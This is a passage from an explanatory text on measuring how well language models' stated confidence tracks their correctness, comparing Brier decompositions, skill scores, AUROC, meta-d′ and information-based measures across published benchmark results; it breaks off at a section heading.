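Murphy devised the decomposition for meteorologists, who rarely face this difficulty when they compare forecasters. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, scored four methods of forecasting rain in Niamey, Niger, over the same days. The uncertainty term was 0.244 for all four because it depends only on how often it rained. The differences between their Brier scores, which ranged from 0.206 to 0.266, therefore came from the forecasts. For a language model, the outcome is whether the model's own answer is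 correct, so two models can have different uncertainty terms even on the same questions.

In a domain where a model is 95% accurate, uncertainty is only 0.0475. If the model gives every answer the same confidence, anywhere from 0.75 to 1, its Brier score will be below 0.09, which is better than Y's score in the familiar domain with perfect calibration. The 95%-accurate model would score about 0.06 even if it were more confident in its wrong answers, giving 0.9 to each correct answer and 1 to each wrong one.

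Hoessly shows the same effect with simulated medical forecasts, based on health survey data in which 7% of people had osteoporosis and 26.3% smoked. He made one set of osteoporosis forecasts 0.1 too high and set the smoking forecasts to the true probabilities. The osteoporosis forecasts still had the better median Brier score, 0.064 against 0.168. This is because, in his formulas, misstating a probability by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected score, while a rise in the true probability from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.07 even for a perfect forecaster.

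Matching the base rates does not fully solve the problem. In another of Hoessly's simulations, events happened half the time in both datasets. Perfect forecasts scored 0.200 where the true probabilities clustered around 0.5, while forecasts with errors of up to 0.2 scored 0.179 where the true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Hoessly advises against comparing Brier scores across datasets, or at least advises doing so only with care.

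Reporting Murphy's terms separately helps, but the maximum resolution, a(1 − a), also depends on accuracy. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells were cancerous. Half the images in every phase were cancerous, so the maximum was 0.25 throughout and resolution could be compared before and after training. At 95% accuracy the maximum would be 0.0475. Z's resolution falls only from 0.0529 to 0.04 between the two domains, but as a share of the maximum it falls from 44% to 17%.

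### The Brier skill score

The usual adjustment compares the Brier score with that of a reference forecast that gives every answer a confidence equal to the base accuracy. The reference has no miscalibration and no resolution, so its Brier score is a(1 − a). The skill score is the proportional improvement on it:

skill = 1 − Brier / (a(1 − a)) = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty

A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 means performance equal to the reference, and there is no lower limit. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) calls the reference a "lazy" approach and treats improvement over it as what matters in practice. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which tests models on questions from prediction markets, also reports a skill score against the base rate.

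| Domain | Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | X | 0.09 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.300 | −0.43 |
| Familiar | Y | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Familiar | Z | 0.0065 | 0.0529 | 0.1204 | 0.074 | 0.39 |
| Unfamiliar | X | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar | Y | 0.01 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.170 | −0.06 |
| Unfamiliar | Z | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.290 | −0.21 |

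In the unfamiliar domain, the winner changes from Y to X. This is reasonable if the aim is to remove the advantage Y gains from its accuracy, but X wins with a score of 0, which is no better than the reference.

The reference forecast also uses a model's accuracy in the unfamiliar domain, which a user does not know in advance. If the reference were instead each model's accuracy in the familiar domain, which the user might know, the skill scores in the unfamiliar domain would be 0.27 for X, 0 for Y and 0.36 for Z. Neither reference is neutral, because the choice between them affects the ranking. Z would go from last to first, largely because its accuracy fell furthest and its old accuracy is therefore the worst guide to its new one.

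Each model also has a reference of its own. Y's extra loss of 0.01 counts against a reference score of 0.16 and costs 0.06 of skill. At 95% accuracy the same extra loss would cost 0.21. (A skill score for several domains pooled together has yet another reference, their combined accuracy.)

As accuracy nears 0% or 100%, the skill score's denominator approaches zero and the score becomes unstable. A model that always reports 0.9 confidence and gets one of 100 answers wrong has a skill score of −0.82. With two wrong answers the score is −0.33, and with none it is undefined. At GPT-4o's accuracy of 2.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a fixed confidence of 0.9 would give a score of about −34.

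A skill score near zero does not prove that the confidence is poor, either. Hoessly notes that even perfect forecasts score close to a(1 − a) when the true probabilities all lie near the average. His perfect osteoporosis forecasts improve on the base-rate forecast's Brier score by only about 0.01, a skill score of roughly 0.17. It is less clear whether this explanation applies to a language model, because its answer to a factual question is already right or wrong when it states its confidence, so more knowledge could in principle remove the uncertainty.

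Pacchiardi and colleagues use a different adjustment, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1994. For each answer, it subtracts the actual forecast's loss from the base-rate forecast's loss, then divides the result by (1 − *a*)² if the stated confidence is above *a* and by *a*² otherwise. As with the skill score, the base-rate forecast gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. In the unfamiliar domain, X gets 0, Y −0.25 and Z −0.14. Although both scores are designed to adjust for accuracy, they rank Y and Z in opposite orders, because Winkler's score divides overconfidence by a much smaller number when accuracy is high.

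### Decompositions without fixed bins

Murphy's formula is exact when all answers in a group share the same confidence. Token probabilities rarely repeat, so researchers must sort them into bins. The terms then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score, and their values depend on the bins chosen. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that the calibration plot for one of their rain forecasts changed drastically depending on whether they used 9, 10 or 11 bins. Their alternative, CORP, determines the groups from the data, assuming only that accuracy does not fall as confidence rises.

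The procedure sorts the answers by confidence and merges neighbouring groups wherever the more confident one is less accurate. Suppose five answers have confidences of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and the second, fourth and fifth are correct. Accuracy in order of confidence is 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third answer is less accurate than the second, so the procedure merges those two into a group with accuracy 0.5. Each answer's recalibrated confidence is the accuracy of its group, which gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

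CORP then compares three Brier scores: 0.172 for the original confidences, 0.10 for the recalibrated ones and 0.24 for a constant equal to the overall accuracy of 0.6. The miscalibration term is how much recalibrating lowers the score, 0.172 − 0.10 = 0.072. The discrimination term is how much lower the recalibrated score is than the constant's, 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.14. The original score always equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus the constant's score, here 0.072 − 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.172, and neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative.

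Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that CORP and Murphy's formula agree when confidence takes distinct values and accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Z meets these conditions, so its terms stay the same. The two methods differ for the 95%-accurate model that was more confident in its mistakes. Murphy's resolution is at its maximum for that model because the two confidence levels perfectly separate correct answers from mistakes, even though the mistakes have the higher confidence. CORP merges the two levels and gives a discrimination of 0, which is the more useful result for anyone relying on the model's confidence. On small samples, however, CORP overstates both miscalibration and discrimination because it fits the recalibrated values to the same answers it scores, and five answers are far too few for a discrimination of 0.14 to mean much.

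Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, applied CORP to classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and predict whether a passage contains the answer to a question. They trained one classifier with real but unhelpful passages as negative examples and another with those passages deleted, then calibrated both on the same data. With Qwen2.5-7B on a standard reading test, the first classifier had a Brier score of 0.088 and the second 0.106. The difference came mostly from discrimination, which was 0.167 for the first and 0.152 for the second, while miscalibration differed by only 0.002.

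The psychologist J. Frank Yates published a decomposition in 1982 that needs no groups at all. The mean of (c − z)² equals the square of the average difference plus the variance of the difference. Expanding that variance gives

Brier = a(1 − a) + (signed gap)² + Var(c) − 2a(1 − a)(m1 − m0)

Var(c) is the variance of confidence, and m1 and m0 are again mean confidence on right and wrong answers. The last term is twice the covariance between confidence and correctness, and the method is named after this covariance. For Z, the sum is 0.1204 + 0.0016 + 0.0256 − 0.0736 = 0.074 in the familiar domain and 0.24 + 0.09 + 0.04 − 0.08 = 0.29 in the unfamiliar one.

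Z discriminates less well in the unfamiliar domain, where m1 − m0 falls from 0.31 to 0.17. Its covariance term is still slightly larger there, but only because a(1 − a) doubles. Yates's formula makes these two factors easy to separate, but it is less informative about calibration. In the familiar domain, the squared signed gap is 0.0016, a quarter of Murphy's reliability term, because the errors in Z's two groups partly cancel.

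### ConfidenceBench

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Brier score as its main measure. It asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each, and required an answer and a probability from 0 to 100. A quarter of the questions involved spatial reasoning, a quarter precise calculation and a quarter the recall of a particular word in a well-known book. The rest had practically unknowable answers, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question also took the test.

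The benchmark's baseline is the expected loss of someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence, which is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. This is a(1 − a) at an accuracy of 25%. Five of the 15 models scored worse. But a perfectly calibrated model that gave every answer the same confidence would also score worse at any accuracy between 25% and 75%, so failing to beat the baseline doesn't show that a model's confidence is worse than a guesser's.

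The table compares some of the results with each model's own base-rate reference. The last two columns are approximations calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | a(1 − a) | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.28 |
| Human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.50 |
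| GPT-5 Standard | 0.766 | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.606 | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.48 |

Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both fail to beat the 0.1875 baseline, but they do better than they would by always stating their own base rates. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite does badly on both comparisons. Its stated probabilities were nearly all close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they bore little relation to whether it was right.

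ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated. Their Brier scores are weak evidence for this. Claude Opus 4.6 comes first only on the unrounded figures, and the scores varied between runs by far more than that difference. Across the 15 models, the correlation between accuracy and Brier score is about −0.90, so the Brier ranking largely follows accuracy. The better evidence is that the two leaders tie despite a 7-point difference in accuracy. Gemini's greater accuracy gives it a lower uncertainty term, which its confidence must partly squander for the totals to match. On the skill score it drops from second to seventh among the models, and its ECE is also higher than Claude's, at 0.086 against 0.069.

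## AUROC and the spread of question difficulty

Z has the best AUROC of the three models in both domains, even though its ECE and Brier score are the worst in the unfamiliar domain. Its AUROC there is 0.71 because it gave the correct answer higher confidence in 1,700 of the 2,400 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

For a model with only two confidence values there is a shortcut. If H is the share of correct answers that have the higher value and F is the share of wrong answers that have it, then

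AUROC = 0.5 + (H − F)/2

In the unfamiliar domain, Z gives 0.9 to 30 of its 40 correct answers and 20 of its 60 wrong ones, so H is 0.75 and F is 0.33. In the familiar domain, H is 78/86 and F is 2/14, so the AUROC is 0.88.

### Only the order matters

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) concludes that a measure of discrimination should, by its definition, depend only on how the probabilities rank.

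AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so any change that preserves their order leaves it the same. Subtracting 0.3 from Z's confidence values in the unfamiliar domain lowers its ECE there to 0, but its AUROC stays at 0.71. Replacing the original values of 0.9 and 0.5 with 0.99 and 0.98 raises ECE to 0.585, and AUROC is still 0.71. A high AUROC is therefore no evidence against overconfidence.

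The same thing happens with real forecasts. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* describes a model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy. Its AUROC was 0.708 for the patients used to develop it and 0.718 for 100 patients elsewhere, but it overestimated the risk in the second group, where inflammation was less common.

### When AUROC depends on accuracy

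AUROC is independent of accuracy, as researchers often describe it, only when the distribution of predictions given the outcome stays fixed (Van Amsterdam, 2024, *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*). Here, that means the distribution of confidence must not change within the correct answers or within the wrong ones. AUROC compares the confidence of these two groups, and the number of answers in each doesn't matter. If we deleted half of Z's correct familiar answers at random, accuracy would fall from 0.86 to about 0.75, but the expected AUROC would still be 0.88.

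A new domain usually changes the spread of question difficulty as well as the proportion of correct answers, and this spread can affect AUROC even when calibration is perfect. A perfectly calibrated model has an AUROC of 0.83 if its confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, but 0.69 if its confidence is spread evenly from 0.8 to 1.

To see where these numbers come from, take two answers from a calibrated model, with confidences c₁ and c₂, where c₁ is higher. The chance that the first is right and the second wrong is c₁(1 − c₂), and the chance of the reverse is c₂(1 − c₁). The difference between these is c₁ − c₂, so confidence orders the answers correctly more often when the values are far apart. If D is the average distance between the confidences of two randomly chosen answers, a calibrated model has

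AUROC = 0.5 + D / (4a(1 − a))

When confidence is spread from 0 to 1, D is 1/3 and *a* is 0.5. When it is spread from 0.8 to 1, D is 1/15 and *a* is 0.9. AUROC depends on accuracy as well as spread. Confidence spread from 0.4 to 0.6 also has a D of 1/15, but its AUROC is only 0.57.

This makes it hard to give an AUROC value a fixed meaning. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, treat values above 0.7 as moderate to high ability to tell known from unknown information. The calibrated model with confidence between 0.8 and 1 would fall just short of that. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models* rejects any such cut-off for usefulness, but for a different reason, which is that discrimination ignores the consequences of mistakes.

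Van Amsterdam explains why calibration and discrimination tend not to both stay the same when a model is used in a new setting. Calibration describes how often the outcome occurs at a given prediction, while discrimination, which AUROC measures, describes which predictions the model gives to cases with a given outcome. If a new hospital sees a different mix of patients, but patients with the same characteristics face the same risk, calibration stays the same and AUROC changes. He argues that this is typical of prognosis. In diagnosis, a disease may produce the same symptoms everywhere but vary in frequency, in which case AUROC stays the same and calibration changes.

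He also re-examined 1,170 validation studies of models for cardiovascular disease and found that AUROC varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. This is weak support, because only 16 of the studies concerned diagnostic models. A language model need not fit either pattern. Z fits neither, because between the two domains its accuracy at confidence 0.9 falls from 0.975 to 0.6 and the share of its correct answers that have that confidence falls from 91% to 75%.

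### Benchmark values for the case-mix effect

Medical statisticians call the influence of the patient population on AUROC a case-mix effect. AUROC tends to be lower when patients resemble one another, even if the model is just as valid for them. For language models, the equivalent of a group of similar patients is a domain where the questions are all about equally hard.

Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, use a benchmark to separate this effect from a real failure of the model. They draw an artificial outcome for each new patient using the model's predicted probability, calculate AUROC from these outcomes, and repeat the process at least 100 times. The result is the AUROC we should expect if every prediction were valid. An observed AUROC well below it points to a fault in the model.

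In one of their simulations, the predictor had the same effect on the outcome in both populations but varied less in the second. AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88, and the benchmark was also 0.88 to 0.89, so the case mix explained the fall. In another, the predictor varied more in the second population but had a weaker effect. AUROC stayed at 0.92 while the benchmark rose to 0.96, so the model had lost validity even though its AUROC was unchanged.

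Nieboer and colleagues also tested a model of death after brain injury, which had an AUROC of 0.71 in the trial used to develop it and between 0.64 and 0.85 in 14 other studies. Two of those studies had almost the same AUROC for different reasons. In the first, the AUROC was 0.68 and the benchmark was 0.69, so the patients were harder to tell apart. In the second, the AUROC was 0.69 but the benchmark was 0.77, which suggests that the model's weights were wrong for those patients.

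To apply the method to Z, we first correct its confidence in the familiar domain by replacing 0.9 with 0.975 and 0.5 with 0.4, the accuracies of the two groups. In the unfamiliar domain, half the answers fall in each group, so AUROC would be 0.83 if the corrected values were still valid there. The different mix of answers therefore explains the fall from 0.88 to 0.83. The further fall to 0.71 occurs because Z's confidence is less informative in the unfamiliar domain.

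The correction has to come from another domain, because recalibrating Z on the unfamiliar answers themselves would make the benchmark 0.71, identical to the observed AUROC, and the comparison would be uninformative. The benchmark also takes the spread of confidence as given, so a model that gives every answer the same confidence has a benchmark and an AUROC of 0.5, whether the questions are equally hard or differ in ways its confidence doesn't reflect.

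### Few mistakes and lucky guesses

AUROC is imprecise in domains where a model makes few mistakes, however many questions it answers correctly. Z gave 14 wrong answers in the familiar domain. If one of them had confidence 0.9 instead of 0.5, AUROC would fall from 0.88 to 0.85. The same change to one of the 60 wrong answers in the unfamiliar domain would lower AUROC by less than 0.01.

An approximate 95% interval for Z's familiar AUROC runs from 0.79 to 0.98, and about 90% of the variance in that estimate comes from the 14 wrong answers. In the radiotherapy study, 25 of the 100 patients developed inflammation, and the interval around the AUROC of 0.718 ran from 0.576 to 0.831.

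Multiple-choice questions add a second problem, because a model can be right by luck. Suppose a model can reliably answer 20 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, with confidence 1 on the first group and 0.25 on the guesses. If it gets 20 of the 80 guesses right, half of its 40 correct answers have the same confidence as the wrong ones, and AUROC is 0.75. If it could reliably answer 80 questions and guessed 20, only 5 of its 85 correct answers would be lucky, and AUROC would be 0.97. Its confidence separates guesses from reliable answers perfectly in both cases, so on open questions, where guesses almost never succeed, AUROC would be about 1 both times.

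Vuorre and Metcalfe (2021), in *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance*, found evidence of this effect in people. People who scored higher on multiple-choice tests also seemed better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but this relationship was absent when they had to produce the answers themselves. A language model's higher AUROC in an easier multiple-choice subject may have the same cause.

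### Five models on seven datasets

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) report accuracy, AUROC and ECE for five open models on seven datasets. In the first four datasets below, the model chooses a label, and its confidence is the probability of that label divided by the total probability of all permitted labels. In the other three, the model writes an answer, and its confidence comes from a version of P(True) rescaled over "Yes" and "No". ECE uses ten groups of equal size. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then AUROC, then ECE.

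| Dataset | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B | Gemma3-4B | Gemma3-12B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 84.4 / 0.817 / 0.149 | 89.1 / 0.778 / 0.100 | 83.9 / 0.788 / 0.154 | 86.5 / 0.747 / 0.129 | 88.3 / 0.826 / 0.037 |
| CommonsenseQA | 78.2 / 0.803 / 0.196 | 85.1 / 0.847 / 0.124 | 69.7 / 0.756 / 0.295 | 78.7 / 0.820 / 0.200 | 81.8 / 0.833 / 0.025 |
| AG News (topics of articles) | 85.6 / 0.750 / 0.132 | 83.5 / 0.710 / 0.155 | 77.8 / 0.718 / 0.211 | 81.6 / 0.683 / 0.179 | 86.2 / 0.809 / 0.086 |
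| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 79.6 / 0.809 / 0.182 | 87.4 / 0.857 / 0.102 | 63.1 / 0.698 / 0.357 | 80.0 / 0.804 / 0.181 | 83.3 / 0.827 / 0.016 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.5 / 0.773 / 0.069 | 96.4 / 0.787 / 0.026 | 86.1 / 0.686 / 0.121 | 92.9 / 0.801 / 0.045 | 65.4 / 0.734 / 0.137 |
| TriviaQA | 54.2 / 0.829 / 0.255 | 73.0 / 0.859 / 0.181 | 53.4 / 0.775 / 0.411 | 72.0 / 0.814 / 0.231 | 60.5 / 0.748 / 0.315 |
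| TriviaQA with a source text | 72.7 / 0.863 / 0.158 | 83.1 / 0.835 / 0.124 | 70.5 / 0.819 / 0.244 | 80.4 / 0.831 / 0.148 | 75.4 / 0.768 / 0.164 |

Across the 35 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy has a correlation of about −0.84 with ECE but only about 0.08 with AUROC. The combinations are not independent, since each model and dataset appears several times, but the contrast is large. Accuracy may still affect AUROC, since lucky guesses and the spread of difficulty can push AUROC in different directions and their effects may cancel out across such varied combinations.

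On BoolQ, Qwen3-30B has a better ECE than Qwen3-4B (0.100 against 0.149) but a worse AUROC (0.778 against 0.817). The difference in ECE comes almost entirely from accuracy. Both models are so confident that their ECE is close to their error rate, and the larger model's error rate is 4.7 percentage points lower.

Lucky guessing cannot explain the AUROC result, because it should give the more accurate model the higher AUROC. If each model either knew an answer for certain or guessed between yes and no, the highest possible AUROC would be about 0.94 for Qwen3-30B and 0.91 for Qwen3-4B. The larger model's remaining mistakes may be harder to detect, or its confidence may be less informative. The table has no error bars, so chance is another possibility.

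ECE and AUROC can also rank domains differently for the same model. Qwen3-4B has a much lower ECE on GSM8K than on TriviaQA (0.069 against 0.255), but a higher AUROC on TriviaQA (0.829 against 0.773). The difference in ECE largely follows accuracy, which is 92.5% on GSM8K and 54.2% on TriviaQA. The case-mix objection could apply to the difference in AUROC, because trivia questions may vary more in difficulty than school mathematics problems do.

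Some differences in ECE are far too large for differences in accuracy to explain. On HellaSwag, GLM4-9B is 3.6 points more accurate than Qwen3-4B, and its ECE is 0.166 lower. Their AUROCs are almost equal, at 0.827 and 0.809. GLM4-9B's overall level of confidence is closer to its accuracy, which AUROC does not measure.

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B further on examples with known answers, which lowered its average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised its average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. Rescaling the old confidence values within each dataset could have lowered ECE this much, but it could not have produced the gain in AUROC. The training must therefore have changed how the model ranked its answers by confidence, or which answers it got right.

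### Eighty models on one benchmark

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared ECE and AUROC on a larger scale in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. They tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with subjects ranging from law to physics. They measured confidence from token probabilities, a number the model stated, and from hedging words such as "probably", which a second language model converted into a score.

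The correlation between the rankings by ECE and AUROC was generally low, and it was close to zero for confidence based on hedging words. High accuracy did not ensure a good result on either score. GPT-4.1 was among the most accurate models but had a high ECE and a low AUROC when Tao and colleagues used token probabilities to measure its confidence. Qwen3-235B in its reasoning mode was about 15 points less accurate than GPT-4.1 but had some of the best scores with all three sources of confidence.

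AUROC was over 10% higher on mathematics, biology, health and physics than on law, philosophy, history and psychology. Tao and colleagues suggest that the structure of reasoning problems helps models to estimate their uncertainty. But the first group of subjects could also contain a wider range of difficulty, or fewer lucky guesses among the correct answers, and either would raise AUROC without any better self-assessment. Deciding between these explanations would require accuracy and the distribution of confidence for each subject. (An AUROC for the whole benchmark also compares answers across subjects, which is a separate problem.)

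A model can get a high AUROC for the wrong reason. When confidence was based on hedging words, small models often had higher AUROCs than large ones. Tao and colleagues found that small models tended to ignore the instructions or leave out any sign of uncertainty. The judging model rated such responses as highly uncertain, and many of them were wrong, so the confidence scores separated right from wrong answers by picking up failures to follow instructions.

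### Signal detection and meta-d′

Psychologists have tried for decades to separate knowledge from self-knowledge, and *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) reviews their methods. Many of these methods are based on signal detection theory, which distinguishes two tasks. In a type-1 task, a person tells two kinds of stimulus apart, such as positive and negative sentences. In a type-2 task, the person tells their own correct answers from their wrong ones. The AUROC of a language model's confidence is a type-2 measure.

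The theory's basic measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d prime"). Let the hit rate be the share of cases of one kind that get the response "yes", and the false-alarm rate the share of cases of the other kind that get it. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A share of 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.84 becomes about 1.

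Park and colleagues used a type-2 version. They asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash's claims matched its results most often, at 91%, compared with 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Gemini was right on 93% of the questions and claimed to know 96% of the answers, so agreement was bound to be high. The published rates imply that Gemini claimed to know the answers to 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong. For Claude, the shares were 84% and 53%. Claude had the higher type-2 d′, at 0.95 compared with 0.68 for Gemini.

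Type-2 AUROC removes the effect of a general tendency to say "yes", but not the effect of the original task's difficulty. Suppose an ideal observer receives noisy evidence about which of two stimuli is present, picks the likelier one, and is more confident when the evidence is further from the dividing line. With a type-1 d′ of 1, this observer is right 69% of the time and has a type-2 AUROC of about 0.66. With a d′ of 3, accuracy rises to 93% and AUROC to 0.90. The observer uses all the available evidence in both cases, but the harder task produces more near-guesses, and nobody can tell in advance which of those will be right.

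Psychologists adjust for this with meta-d′, which is the d′ an ideal observer would have needed to produce the confidence ratings. They estimate it from those ratings alone, then divide it by the actual d′, calculated from the answers, to get the M-ratio. The M-ratio is 1 if confidence reflects all the evidence used for the answers. An observer with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.5 has an M-ratio of 0.75.

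Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures. All the traditional ones depended strongly on task performance, while the M-ratio (meta-d′ divided by d′) and similar ratios depended on it only weakly. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ instead did not work well.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied the M-ratio to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. In three tasks, the models judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed the word "the". They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others.

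M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model used less information for its confidence than for its answers. Type-2 AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′, so it largely followed how easy the task was for the model. For both GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed significantly across tasks but M-ratio did not. Mistral judging speech and writing had a lower AUROC than DeepSeek judging sentiment, but a higher M-ratio.

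### Why the M-ratio does not suit free answers

The M-ratio requires a choice between two alternatives, because d′ is calculated from how often the model picks one alternative when it is true and how often it picks the same one when the other is true. A question such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" doesn't offer two alternatives. Researchers can relabel the answers as correct and incorrect and run the calculation anyway, but Servajean and Servajean warn that the assumptions behind meta-d′ may then fail.

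Cacioli (2026) makes a stronger objection to the M-ratio (meta-d′/d′) in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* After relabelling, d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of correctness and confidence, so their ratio should be close to 1 regardless of the model's self-knowledge. Departures from 1 reflect the shapes of the confidence distributions. Cacioli used the M-ratio in an earlier version of the paper and removed the measure for this reason.

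The ratio can also be unstable when d′ is small. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026), one model answered the same 3,000 trivia questions twice, once with its weights stored at lower numerical precision. Arts and literature had the lowest M-ratio of four domains at the lower precision (0.61) and the highest at the higher precision (1.54). The domains ranked in the same order by AUROC both times. Every d′ was below 1 and some were below 0.5, so modest shifts in d′, the denominator, changed the ratio a lot. The objection to relabelling also applies here because the model gave free-form answers.

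### An information-based measure

In place of the M-ratio, Cacioli adopts a measure from the neuroscientist Peter Dayan that makes no assumption about two alternatives. Before we see a model's confidence, our uncertainty about whether an answer is correct is the entropy of its accuracy, H = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a). It is 1 bit when half the answers are correct and falls towards 0 as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. Seeing the confidence reduces this uncertainty by an amount called mutual information. The measure is the share of the uncertainty that the confidence removes:

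information share = mutual information / H

The share is 0 for X and Y because their confidence never varies. For Z in the unfamiliar domain, H is 0.971 bits. Knowing an answer's confidence reduces the average uncertainty to 0.846 bits, so the share is 0.13. Z's share in the familiar domain is 0.44. Murphy's resolution as a share of its maximum applies the same idea to variance instead of entropy and gives similar values, 17% and 44%.

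Cacioli tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures (settings that control how random its output is), giving 224,000 answers. Confidence was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, sorted into eight groups. Even meaningless confidence values appear slightly informative in a finite sample, so Cacioli shuffled the confidence values 2,000 times and subtracted the average information that remained.

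The table gives the results for TriviaQA at a temperature of 1. The rows for subjects give information shares.

| | Llama-3 Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama-3 Instruct | Gemma-2 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.478 | 0.560 | 0.584 | 0.627 |
| AUROC | 0.847 | 0.792 | 0.833 | 0.760 |
| Information share, overall | 0.300 | 0.206 | 0.263 | 0.151 |
| History and politics | 0.297 | 0.192 | 0.244 | 0.143 |
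| Arts and literature | 0.324 | 0.213 | 0.314 | 0.191 |
| Geography | 0.284 | 0.184 | 0.241 | 0.084 |
| Science and technology | 0.256 | 0.148 | 0.140 | 0.079 |
| Pop culture | 0.331 | 0.303 | 0.345 | 0.275 |
| Sports | 0.269 | 0.213 | 0.350 | 0.127 |

Science and technology has the lowest share for all four models. Pop culture has the highest share for three of them, and sports has the highest for Llama-3 Instruct. Gemma-2's confidence is more than three times as informative about pop culture as about science, while the informativeness of Llama-3 Base's confidence varies much less between subjects.

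The four models ranked in the same order by information share and by AUROC on both question sets, so adjusting for accuracy did not change the ranking here. Accuracy did not reliably predict the ranking. Its rank correlation with information share was −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0 on Natural Questions. An earlier version of the paper reported a perfect inverse relationship on TriviaQA, which disappeared after Cacioli corrected errors in the automatic grading.

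The measure is relevant to one practical use of confidence, deciding which answers to keep. When Cacioli kept only the more confident half of each model's answers, accuracy rose by 26.3 points for Llama-3 Base, from 47.8% to 74.0%, but by only 17.4 points for Gemma-2. The four models ranked the same by accuracy gain as by information share. This would happen by chance one time in 24, and AUROC would have predicted the same order.

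Accuracy fell in all four models as temperature rose, but the information share varied by less than 0.03 in three of them between temperatures of 0.3 and 1. In the fourth, Llama-3 Base, it varied by 0.10 over the same range.

All four models are small, and the method needs token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. These probabilities also partly measure how fluent an answer is. Cacioli estimates that 18.4% of the answers the corrected grader still rejects are correct, and that this rate differs between models, so the rankings of models with similar scores are unreliable.

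Dividing by the entropy of accuracy does not remove the case-mix effect either. For the two perfectly calibrated models, the information share is 0.28 when confidence is spread from 0 to 1 and 0.07 when spread from 0.8 to 1. The low shares for science and technology could therefore mean that the models are poor at estimating whether their scientific answers are correct, or that the science questions in TriviaQA vary less in difficulty than the film and music questions.

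## Binning and sample size

For X, Y and Z, we calculated expected calibration error (ECE) by grouping answers with identical confidence values. Token probabilities almost never repeat, so grouping them this way would leave about one answer in each group. The accuracy of a single answer is either 0 or 1, which creates a large gap between confidence and accuracy even for a perfectly calibrated model. Researchers therefore sort answers into bins of similar confidence, and their choice of bins affects the ECE.

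Equal-width bins divide the confidence range from 0 to 1 into intervals of the same length. Equal-count bins, also called equal-mass or adaptive bins, are made by sorting the answers by confidence and splitting them into groups of the same size. If a model gives most answers a confidence above 0.9, most of them land in the top one or two equal-width bins, while equal-count binning spreads them over many bins.

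In Pavlovic's example of nine predictions, ECE is 0.104 with five equal-width bins and 0.176 with ten. One prediction has a confidence of exactly 0.70, which lies on the edge between two of the ten bins. Moving it from the lower bin to the upper one raises ECE to 0.236.

### Two opposite errors

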